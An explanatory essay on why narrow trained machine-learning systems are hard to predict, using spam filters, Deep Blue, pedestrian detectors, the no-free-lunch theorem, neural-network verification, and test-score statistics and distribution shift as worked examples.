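# Why single-task machine-learning systems are hard to predict, and how their training shapes the ways they fail

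## What is a narrow trained system, and how does it differ from a program written by hand?

In machine learning, people make software by supplying examples and a procedure for fitting them, and the computer works out the details of the behaviour. A narrow system is built or trained for a single task, with a fixed kind of input and output. For example, one system takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia, and another takes a Go position and returns a move. People usually contrast narrow systems with large language models, which can attempt thousands of different tasks.

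Some narrow systems are rule-based programs, which involve no learning. Their behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote, and for most of the history of computing that was what "program" meant. A trained system, or model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples or by trial and error. In *Machine Learning and Safety-critical Systems*, Kruchten describes the difference as a change in the order of work. In the older pattern, the computer takes a program and an input and produces a result. In machine learning, it first takes a general-purpose learning program and a set of training examples and produces a second program, which then handles the inputs that users care about. People write the learning program and can review it line by line, but nobody writes the program it produces.

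### Filtering spam with written rules

Spam filtering is a good small example because engineers have tried both hand-written rules and trained systems and published the results. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes about six months spent writing software that looked for typical features of spam, such as a message that opens with "Dear Friend" or a subject line in capitals that ends in eight exclamation points. Rules like these work surprisingly well at first. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly flagged as spam). The last few percent of spam were harder to catch, because each stricter rule caught a little more spam but also threw away more real mail. Most people mind losing a real message far more than seeing an advertisement.

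Four years earlier, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) had made similar complaints about the commercial filters of the time. Users had to write their own rules, get them right, and keep revising them as the junk changed. The rules also gave only a yes or no, without a degree of confidence that a cautious user could act on.

### The same task with fitted weights

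One of the simplest trained filters uses logistic regression, a method that Stanford's *Logistic Regression* teaching slides present as the foundation of neural networks. The filter counts how often each listed word appears in a message. It multiplies each count x by that word's weight w, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The score z can be any number, so the filter converts it into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. If p is above 0.5, the filter sends the message to the junk folder.

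Training has to find the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the training target and that the procedure tries to make small. For logistic regression the usual loss on one message is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single message with true label y (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate) the shift has a simple form:

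new weight = old weight + step size × (y − p) × count

An exercise from Boyd-Graber's *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* shows the arithmetic, here with four mail words in place of the original letters. All weights start at zero and the step size is 1. The first training message is spam, and it contains "click" four times, "offer" three times and "account" once. With zero weights the score is 0, the probability of spam p is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The error y − p is 0.5, so each word's weight rises by half its count. "Click" goes to 2, "offer" to 1.5 and "account" to 0.5, while "minutes", which did not appear, stays at zero. The bias rises to 0.5. The same message now scores 13.5, its probability of spam is above 0.99999, and its loss is close to zero.

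That is a very large step, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In a classroom example from Bryn Mawr, with a step size of 0.1 and word counts of 3 and 2, one step moves the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.67. Real training takes many steps over thousands of messages or more. But even after one step, the weight of 1.5 for "offer" comes from the word's three occurrences in one message, not from a person's decision.

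The training distribution is the source of the messages, described by how likely each kind of message is to appear. In the standard setup, given in lecture notes by Fox (2014), the examples are assumed to be independent draws from this distribution, and the trainer wants a low expected loss over all of it. The average loss on the training examples serves as an estimate of that expected loss. Since a model can fit its own examples too closely, trainers also use a held-out test, which scores the model on examples from the same source that they kept out of training.

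Sahami and colleagues trained a junk email filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. They used naive Bayes, a method that sets its numbers by counting instead of by gradient steps. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. They then added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", and the figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. The percentages imply that the test held about 76 legitimate messages, so the 100% means that the filter flagged none of those 76 or so as junk. People still contributed a lot by choosing the features, and training set how much each one counted.

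Graham's own trained filter also worked by counting. It used about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, it combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5. Graham reports that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. He had not thought of some of the strongest evidence, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

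### Where a mistake lives

Suppose the "click" rule throws away a note from a colleague who wrote "click here for the agenda". The filter's owner can find the line responsible, see at once why it misfired, and add an exception for known senders. This change doesn't affect messages without the word "click".

One spam that got past Graham's trained filter advertised a web-hosting service and happened to be full of words from his ordinary mail, including "perl", "python", his own name and a friend's surname. Of the fifteen words whose numbers the filter used, twelve pointed towards innocence and three ("guarantee", "cgi", "prices") towards spam. Graham's formula combines those numbers into a probability of spam below one in a trillion. None of the fifteen numbers was wrong; the error lay in how they were combined. "Perl", for example, was rare in the spam Graham received, and raising its number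 would have put his legitimate mail about programming at risk. Graham suggested scoring pairs of words instead of single ones, which would have meant rebuilding the whole filter.

The other way to repair a model is to train it further on the case it got wrong. The four-word filter shows what this can do. Its second training message is legitimate, perhaps a treasurer's note, with "offer" once, "account" three times and "minutes" four times. The filter gives it a score of 3.5, or a 97% probability of spam. One more gradient step fixes that:

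| | Count in message 1 (spam) | Weight after step 1 | Count in message 2 (legitimate) | Weight after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| offer | 3 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| account | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | −2.41 |
| minutes | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | −3.88 |
| bias | – | 0.50 | – | −0.47 |

After the repair, the filter passes the treasurer's note and still scores the original spam above 0.99, but it also lets a short scam into the inbox. The scam contains "offer" once and "account" once, and was in neither training step. The repair lowered the filter's estimate that it was spam from 92% to 9%.

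Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Writing from experience at Google, they apply it to a model's inputs, the choice of training data and nearly every setting of the training procedure. They offer it as a rule of thumb, without measuring how many outputs typically change or by how much, and it does not mean that every retraining does damage. A careful team compares the old and new models on a large set of cases before switching, but it cannot limit the change in advance to the one case that prompted it.

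Programs written by hand can also fail badly. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. In the late 1990s, companies had to correct huge quantities of software whose programmers had left room for only two digits of the year. Expert systems, which chain together rules taken from human specialists, fail in much the same way when a case falls outside what the specialists had in mind. In a large program, fixing one rule can also break another. The main advantage of written code is that engineers can usually trace a failure to particular instructions and see what the programmer had assumed.

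How much of that advantage disappears with training depends on the model. Kruchten notes that engineers of safety-critical software test every line and every possible path of execution, and calls a trained model "completely opaque" by comparison. Graham's filter was less opaque than that, because he could print out and read its word scores. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, say an auditor has a fair chance of understanding a decision tree, which is a learned sequence of simple questions, but may have almost no chance of understanding a complicated neural network.

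### Three things one might want to predict

People who call trained systems unpredictable can mean quite different things, and a spam filter is predictable in some senses and unpredictable in others.

Anyone with the filter can find out whether it will send a particular message to the junk folder by running it on that message. Most trained models are deterministic once training ends, so the same input gives the same output every time, although some systems draw random numbers on purpose and some hardware introduces small variations. It is much harder to know the outputs for all possible inputs without running the model on each one. Sahami and colleagues described each message by 500 features. If each feature is a plain yes or no, there are 2^500 possible inputs, roughly a 3 followed by 150 zeros. That is too many to check, even though the system is tiny by current standards.

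A held-out test often gives a good estimate of the filter's average error rate, the share of next month's mail it will misfile, provided that mail comes from the same source as the test messages. The estimate doesn't show which messages the filter will misfile, much as an insurer can be fairly sure how many houses will catch fire without knowing which ones.

The hardest thing to predict is how the filter will fail in new conditions, such as when spammers change their wording or someone installs it on another person's mailbox. Engineers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. In Graham's mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password, since his friends used it and spammers never did. It would not help in the mailbox of someone who never writes about programming. Graham expected spammers to adapt, and guessed that future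 spam would be a bland line or two and a link. He based that guess on how spammers do business. He could not have derived it from the filter's error rate, which is an average over familiar mail and doesn't identify which unfamiliar messages the filter will misclassify.

### The toaster and Deep Blue

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare a toaster with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A toaster's designer pictures what the heating element will do to the bread and builds accordingly, so everything the toaster is meant to do was in the designer's mind beforehand. Deep Blue's programmers could not work this way, because there are far too many chess positions for anyone to store a good move for each. Even if they had somehow done so, the machine would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. They therefore gave up the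 ability to predict its individual moves. In exchange, according to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they had justified confidence that the moves would tend to steer the game towards winning positions.

Predicting a system's overall tendency is different from predicting a single output. Deep Blue's team could predict what its moves would aim at much better than whether it would beat Garry Kasparov. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a draw was the most likely result of the match, and that he still expected one going into the last game. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

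Deep Blue was also mostly a hand-written program. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that the program scored a position by adding up the values of about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file, and that people created or tuned the large majority of the patterns and values by hand. Automated tools helped in two places. One showed that the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the match. Grandmasters chose the opening moves. The surprises came from the search, which examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or more than 20 billion in three minutes. Because hundreds of processors shared the job, the search was not deterministic, which made the machine harder to debug and less repeatable than an ordinary trained spam filter.

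A program written by hand can also be hard to predict, because even a short list of rules can have consequences that its writers cannot work out once a computer applies the rules billions of times. But Deep Blue's builders had something that a trained system lacks: parts that people had named and could argue about. When grandmasters found a weakness in Deep Blue's play, the team could try to say what the weakness was, and often add or adjust a pattern to deal with it.

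Their program also had ordinary bugs. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* relates one designer's account of the first game, in which a glitch kept the machine from selecting any move it had analysed, so it played a random one. The team fixed the bug before the second game. An opponent can mistake a malfunction for a move too good to foresee, and by this account Kasparov took the random move for deep strategy.

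Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the contrast to introduce a larger one, between systems that work in one domain and a general intelligence that would act in many. They write that for single-domain systems it is "relatively easy to envisage the sort of safety issues" that may result. This is surely partly right, since a chess program can lose at chess and a spam filter can lose mail, but neither will crash a car. The claim is comparative, though, and it covers the kinds of problems that may arise rather than the specific failures.

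The essay's own examples show that narrow systems can still fail in unexpected ways. A toaster is about as narrow as a machine can be, yet it may catch fire if someone puts a cloth in it, because it carries out its design in a setting the designer never pictured. The essay also describes two imagined single-task systems: a bank's loan-scoring model that never sees an applicant's race but still turns down black applicants, perhaps by using their past addresses, and a luggage scanner that misses a pistol when a certain shape lies next to it. The sort of failure is easy to envisage in both cases, but the bank would still have to discover what its model was using, and the scanner's operator would have to find the shape before a smuggler did. Whether single-domain safety is easy in practice depends on how much it helps to know the sort of failure without knowing the instance, and answering that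 requires evidence from real systems.

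## Why can a trained system's behaviour not be written down in advance?

To list a system's failures in advance, people would have to know both what it should do and what it will do on every input. For most trained systems, they have only a partial description of what the system should do. They can find out what it will do by running it on one input at a time, or sometimes by mathematical proof.

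People mostly use machine learning for tasks where nobody can state the rule, so they train the system with examples and a loss instead. Graham could recognise spam at a glance, but he spent six months writing rules without capturing how he did it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this kind of knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out from a million others without being able to explain how.

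### Specifying "detect pedestrians"

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for software in cars, assumes that engineers can write complete safety requirements for a component and then check each stage of the design against them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anyone can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian, because rules capture everyday human categories only partly and people also need examples.

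*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This excludes someone in a wheelchair and someone who has fallen over in the road, though a car must avoid both. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" comes closer to the intent, but the engineers then have to decide whether to count a life-size figure on the side of a bus, or a pair of legs behind a parked van. According to *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), a specification may also need to cover pose, activity, lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of the person is hidden. Such a list helps a team collect varied images, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding from the pixels whether an image contains a person.

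Engineers write requirements for pedestrian detectors, and some parts of them are exact. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a documented safety argument for an emergency braking system, requires the detector to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. The developers checked the four seconds against braking distances, but the requirement doesn't define "pedestrian". Another requirement is that the detector reject false alarms that don't resemble the training data, so its meaning depends on the training examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a requirement that the box the system draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. An engineer can measure that, but only after someone decides whether an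 umbrella, for example, counts as part of the person.

Suppose a team collects 100,000 street images and has people label them. The labels specify the answer for those images, including borderline ones that different labellers may have judged differently, but not for any other image. An ordinary loss function also penalises missing a child in front of the car as much as missing an adult on a distant pavement, unless someone weights the two errors differently, so even the training target may not be quite what people want.

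Labels on single images don't cover behaviour over time either. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception software did not classify her consistently, so the vehicle could not predict her path.

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that a training set is no substitute for a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, while a training set is finite, may not represent the conditions of use, and often contains few dangerous cases because they are rare. They also assessed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and found that about half no longer apply without a specification, even if people can read the model. Car makers still set targets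 for perception, but an engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described them as high-level metrics, such as safety and comfort, and "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

Some narrow tasks have an exact goal. The rules of Go specify who has won any finished game, but they don't specify the best move in each position, which is what a Go system has to produce.

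### Too many inputs to list

Without a rule, a team would need a table with the right output for every input, and even small images have too many possible inputs to list. The standard small image in machine learning is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey. There are 256^784 possible images of this kind, or about 10^1888. A computer checking a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. A colour image of the size many photo classifiers take has 150,528 pixel values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

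Most of these images look like static, and nobody needs to know how a digit reader would label them, but even without them there are too many to list. For example, if an ordinary picture of a 7 has no pixel at full black or full white, each pixel can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker. That gives 3^784 pictures, about 10^374, which all look like the same 7 to a person.

A short rule can specify the right answer for a very large number of inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and the rules of arithmetic give the right answer for every pair. Recognising pedestrians in images is harder because there are too many possible images to list in a table with their right answers, and there is no short rule to use instead.

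### Why examples do not settle the remaining cases

The training procedure therefore has to fill in the outputs for inputs outside the training set. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the examples alone cannot determine how. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of porridge. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Two kinds remain, and the six results are compatible with all four possibilities for them:

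| Truth about the two untried bowls | Share wrong if the learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Share wrong if it predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only bowl A is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only bowl B is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner that predicts one of each also averages 1/2. More generally, if each input in a finite set can have one of two labels and every labelling of the whole set is equally probable, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs left out of its training set. This is because for every labelling that makes a prediction on an unseen input right, there is another that differs only on that input and makes the prediction wrong. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with k labels the expected error is (k − 1)/k, so it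 would be 90% for a system that reads the ten digits.

Practitioners often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means picking the one that does best on examples kept out of its training. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible labellings, picking the method that does worst on those examples works just as well.

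Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any procedure that goes from data to predictions must prefer some of the labellings that fit the data over others. This preference is its inductive bias. But they deny that all learning algorithms are therefore equally good. That conclusion depends on giving every labelling the same probability, which makes the label of each unseen bowl a fair coin toss, whatever the other bowls were like. This amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, and they see no reason to assume it.

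### Why learning works anyway

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are far from random. They measure the complexity of a string of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost no strings can be compressed much, and the chance that a random string can be shortened by even 20 bits is less than 1 in 500,000. Yet when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most shrank far below their original size. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones, so their bias also suits kinds of data they weren't designed for.

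Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence about this bias from a small experiment in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple. When the researchers weakened the preference for simple functions by starting training from larger random weights, the error on simple functions rose markedly. All the learners did badly when the true function was very complex.

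Researchers are still studying the reason for this preference. In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) derives an exponential bias towards simple functions from repeatedly applying simple logical rules in a fully connected structure, and suggests that something similar happens in neural networks.

This is a good answer to the claim that learning cannot be justified, and it explains why trained systems do well on average, but it is much less help in predicting the output on a particular new input. In the seven-bit experiment, networks that differed only in their random starting weights fitted the same 64 examples but learned many different functions. Goldblum and colleagues also address whether a learner generalises on a given problem, and treat failures on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs as a separate question.

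### Proving facts about a finished network

After training, the weights completely describe the system's behaviour because they fix its output for every input. But people cannot learn general facts about that behaviour by reading a list of weights. Formal verification can prove some of these facts, and a proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype in which 45 small networks, together taking up less than three megabytes, replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, whose size had raised concerns about running it on certified flight hardware. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions ("clear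 of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks is used. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a bad instruction between the tested points.

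A verifier needs a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The verifier then searches the region for an input that violates the condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds throughout the region.

A toy network, adapted from one in *Reluplex*, shows how the search works. It has a single input x and two hidden nodes. One node computes x and the other computes −x, and each passes on its value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these two values. Suppose the property to check is that the output never exceeds 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2.

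The verifier first works out a range for each node. The x node can pass on at most 2 and the −x node at most 1, so the output is at most 3. This bound is too loose to show that the output stays below 2.5, because calculating the ranges separately ignores the fact that the two nodes are never positive together. So the verifier splits the problem. If x is at least 0, the output is x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is at most 1. Both are below 2.5, so the property holds for every x in the region, including the infinitely many values that nobody tested. If the limit had been 1.5, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

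Each ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes of this kind. Once the verifier fixes which nodes pass on a positive value, the rest of the calculation is linear and a standard algorithm can solve it. In the worst case, the verifier must go through 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every instance. In practice, trying both cases for about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

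Researchers tested ten properties of the networks. None of the 42 networks checked ever answered "clear of conflict" for an aircraft directly ahead. Another search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, an error that engineers planned to remove by retraining. A third property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. On reflection, the engineers accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous instruction, so the mistake was in the property that people had written.

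### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017 a single ACAS Xu property took about 110 hours of computing on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. For image classifiers, the usual question is whether the label of one particular image stays the same when the pixels change by up to a stated amount. The best results on some of the sets were:

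| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18, all proofs |
| TinyImageNet classifier (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (very small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

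Size is not the only thing that matters, since the largest network caused no trouble on its 18 questions while much smaller ones did. The percentages are hard to compare because the people who propose the questions often remove the easy ones. In a broader trial that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on only 5% of 60,000 questions about six classifiers trained to be robust. A proof about one image covers all the tiny variations of it, which are too numerous to test one by one.

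The verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer and more than 3,000 correct ones.

### Why a proof covers only what someone could write down

ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs are named quantities, so "close and straight ahead" can be written as a range of distances and a range of angles. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian in this way. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so faster verifiers won't remove this obstacle.

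Researchers avoid having to define a pedestrian by asking narrower questions, such as whether small pixel changes to an image that a person has already labelled affect the system's output. The answers do not cover new photographs, which will differ from every labelled image by far more than a few shades of grey.

A more ambitious method uses a second network to describe the region. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns handwritten digits that such a network has slanted by varying amounts. Six tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. These proofs cover a change that people would recognise as realistic, but they apply only to the slanted digits that the second network can produce, and nobody has written down how well those match real handwriting.

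Even when the inputs have names, showing that a system gives a safe answer at each moment does not show that the whole flight is safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) notes that verification tools check simple relations between input and output. To show that a whole encounter is safe, engineers also have to calculate every position the two aircraft could reach as one instruction follows another. This method established safety for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. The guarantees depend on a description of how the aircraft move and respond, which people again have to write.

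### Reading a network's internals

A verifier uses a network's weights without anyone having to understand them, but knowing what the parts of the network do would be even more useful. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a person who could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning might spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows a lot about pedestrians. But people can rarely follow a neural network's reasoning. The two researchers count about three quarters of the verification methods in ISO 26262 as unusable when engineers cannot interpret the model, even if they have a specification.

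Anyone can see how the toy network with two hidden nodes works, and researchers have partly succeeded in doing the same for larger single-task networks. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could use the network's internal activity to predict where it would push the boxes, and they could change its route by altering that activity. These predictions cover only one puzzle at a time, while the network is running on it, so they do not provide a list of the puzzles it will fail to solve.

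## What does a high test score promise, and what does it leave open?

Proofs cover only a small part of what a pedestrian detector or an X-ray reader does, so their developers rely mainly on tests on held-out data. Statistical theory supports this practice under conditions that are often hard to meet.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose the test cases are independent draws from the distribution that the model will meet in use, and that nobody used them to build or choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how misleading the test can be. For n test cases and any gap t,

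P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 cases and a gap of 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e^(−8) is about 0.0007. So if a model gets 5% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate is almost certainly between 3% and 7%, because fewer than one test in a thousand would be off by more than two percentage points. A tighter calculation in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the same margin with 99.99% confidence.

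The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the model. A spam filter with 2^500 possible inputs needs no larger a test than one with a thousand possible inputs, and people can measure a network's average error rate quite precisely without understanding anything inside it. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many test cases.

If a model passes all n of its tests, people can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It works because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) and drops to about 5% when pn reaches 3. For example, the junk filter of Sahami and colleagues flagged none of about 76 legitimate messages, which is compatible with losing one legitimate message in 25. To show that a system fails less than once in a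 million uses, a team would need about three million tests without a failure.

Both results hold only if the team didn't use the same test to choose the model. If a team scores 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's bound on the chance that at least one score is off by at least two points rises a thousandfold, to 67%. For an error of at least three points, the bound is still only 0.003%, so choosing among many models can do little harm. But this calculation assumes that the team fixed all 1,000 models before testing any of them. In practice, people use earlier scores to adjust each new model, and the test can gradually become part of the training.

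### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest puzzles

An experiment by the science writer Aatish Bhatia shows how much an accurate average can leave out. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026), he trained a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to solve the 15 puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. The network never saw any human language. Its vocabulary had 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each training example began with 16 symbols describing a scrambled board, followed by the moves that solved it and a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved. Each move was written as the number of the tile that slides into the empty square.

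Bhatia generated a million random boards, had a conventional algorithm solve each one, and trained the network to predict the next symbol in these solutions. Before training, the network produced random moves, most of them physically impossible. Bhatia then tested the trained network on 3,000 new random boards, and it solved 99.9% of them. It played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996, solved two more with different moves, and failed on two. It could not have done this by memorising answers, since the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable boards and the training set covered 0.00001% of them.

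He then gave it a board that was one move from solved. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. On an already solved board, where the right answer was an immediate full stop, it again made a few moves and lost. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence would not have warned anyone of the mistakes.

The reason is that Bhatia drew the boards at random, and a random board is almost always well scrambled. Most need at least 30 moves even with perfect play, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved. The expected number of boards that close to solved was about 0.3 among the million training boards and 0.001 among the 3,000 test boards. Every training solution passed through nearly solved boards at the end, but only after a long run of moves. The network almost certainly never saw a board one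 move from solved written out at the start. Bhatia found that its success rate was close to perfect at the difficulties that were common in training and fell steeply on easier boards, which is the opposite of how people learn the puzzle.

The score of 99.9% was still correct. Even if the network failed on every board within 20 moves of solved, its error rate would rise by only about 0.00003 percentage points. A tester would have to draw about nine million random boards to have a 95% chance of including one that close to solved.

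How much this weakness matters depends on who uses the network. Among random boards, an easy one comes up about once in three million games, but a beginner who wants help with easy boards will use it almost entirely on those. An average test score can therefore hide a failure that appears at once when the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

Quanta Magazine describes an earlier case with a larger model. A team fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on 1.8 million multiplications, and the model did very well on new problems that resembled them. The training examples included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems, but the model answered only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems correctly.

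### When the rare group is hard to find

Once someone thinks to test easy boards separately, doing so is simple, because a program can generate as many as the tester wants. With photographs or patients, people have to find and label the rare cases. Rare cases are sometimes the most important, as record-breaking storms are for a weather model.

Researchers often study the problem with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. They report accuracy separately for each group, meaning each combination of bird and background. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a model with 57.3% accuracy on its worst group, although models trained this way have high average accuracy. If such a group made up 5% of a test, its errors would add only about two points to the overall error rate. Kumar finds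 training images whose classification flips easily under a fixed disturbance and gives them more influence in training. This raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8% without group labels, compared with 85.8% when the true labels were used.

Scoring each group separately requires enough examples of each. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several methods of repairing such models when data are scarce. The scores used to choose between repaired models were much higher than the scores on the final test, and on some datasets choosing by them gave the wrong settings. A rare group may have only two examples in the data used for choosing. A model that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right, so among dozens of such models, several will look perfect by luck.

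### Three ways in which conditions change

The other gap opens when the cases met in use come from a different distribution. Researchers classify these shifts by which part of the distribution changes. If x is an input and y is its correct label, the probability of meeting the pair can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studies models that name the animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. New cameras differ from the old ones in angle, lighting and background, but the correct label for a photograph of a zebra is still "zebra".

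In label shift, the classes become more or less common, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from one hospital's patient data and is then used at another hospital. Suppose the model flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. At a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are right. At one where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill patients and 99 healthy ones, so only one alarm in twelve is right. Doctors would care about that drop, but they couldn't detect it from the model's accuracy, which is correctly measured as 90% at both hospitals.

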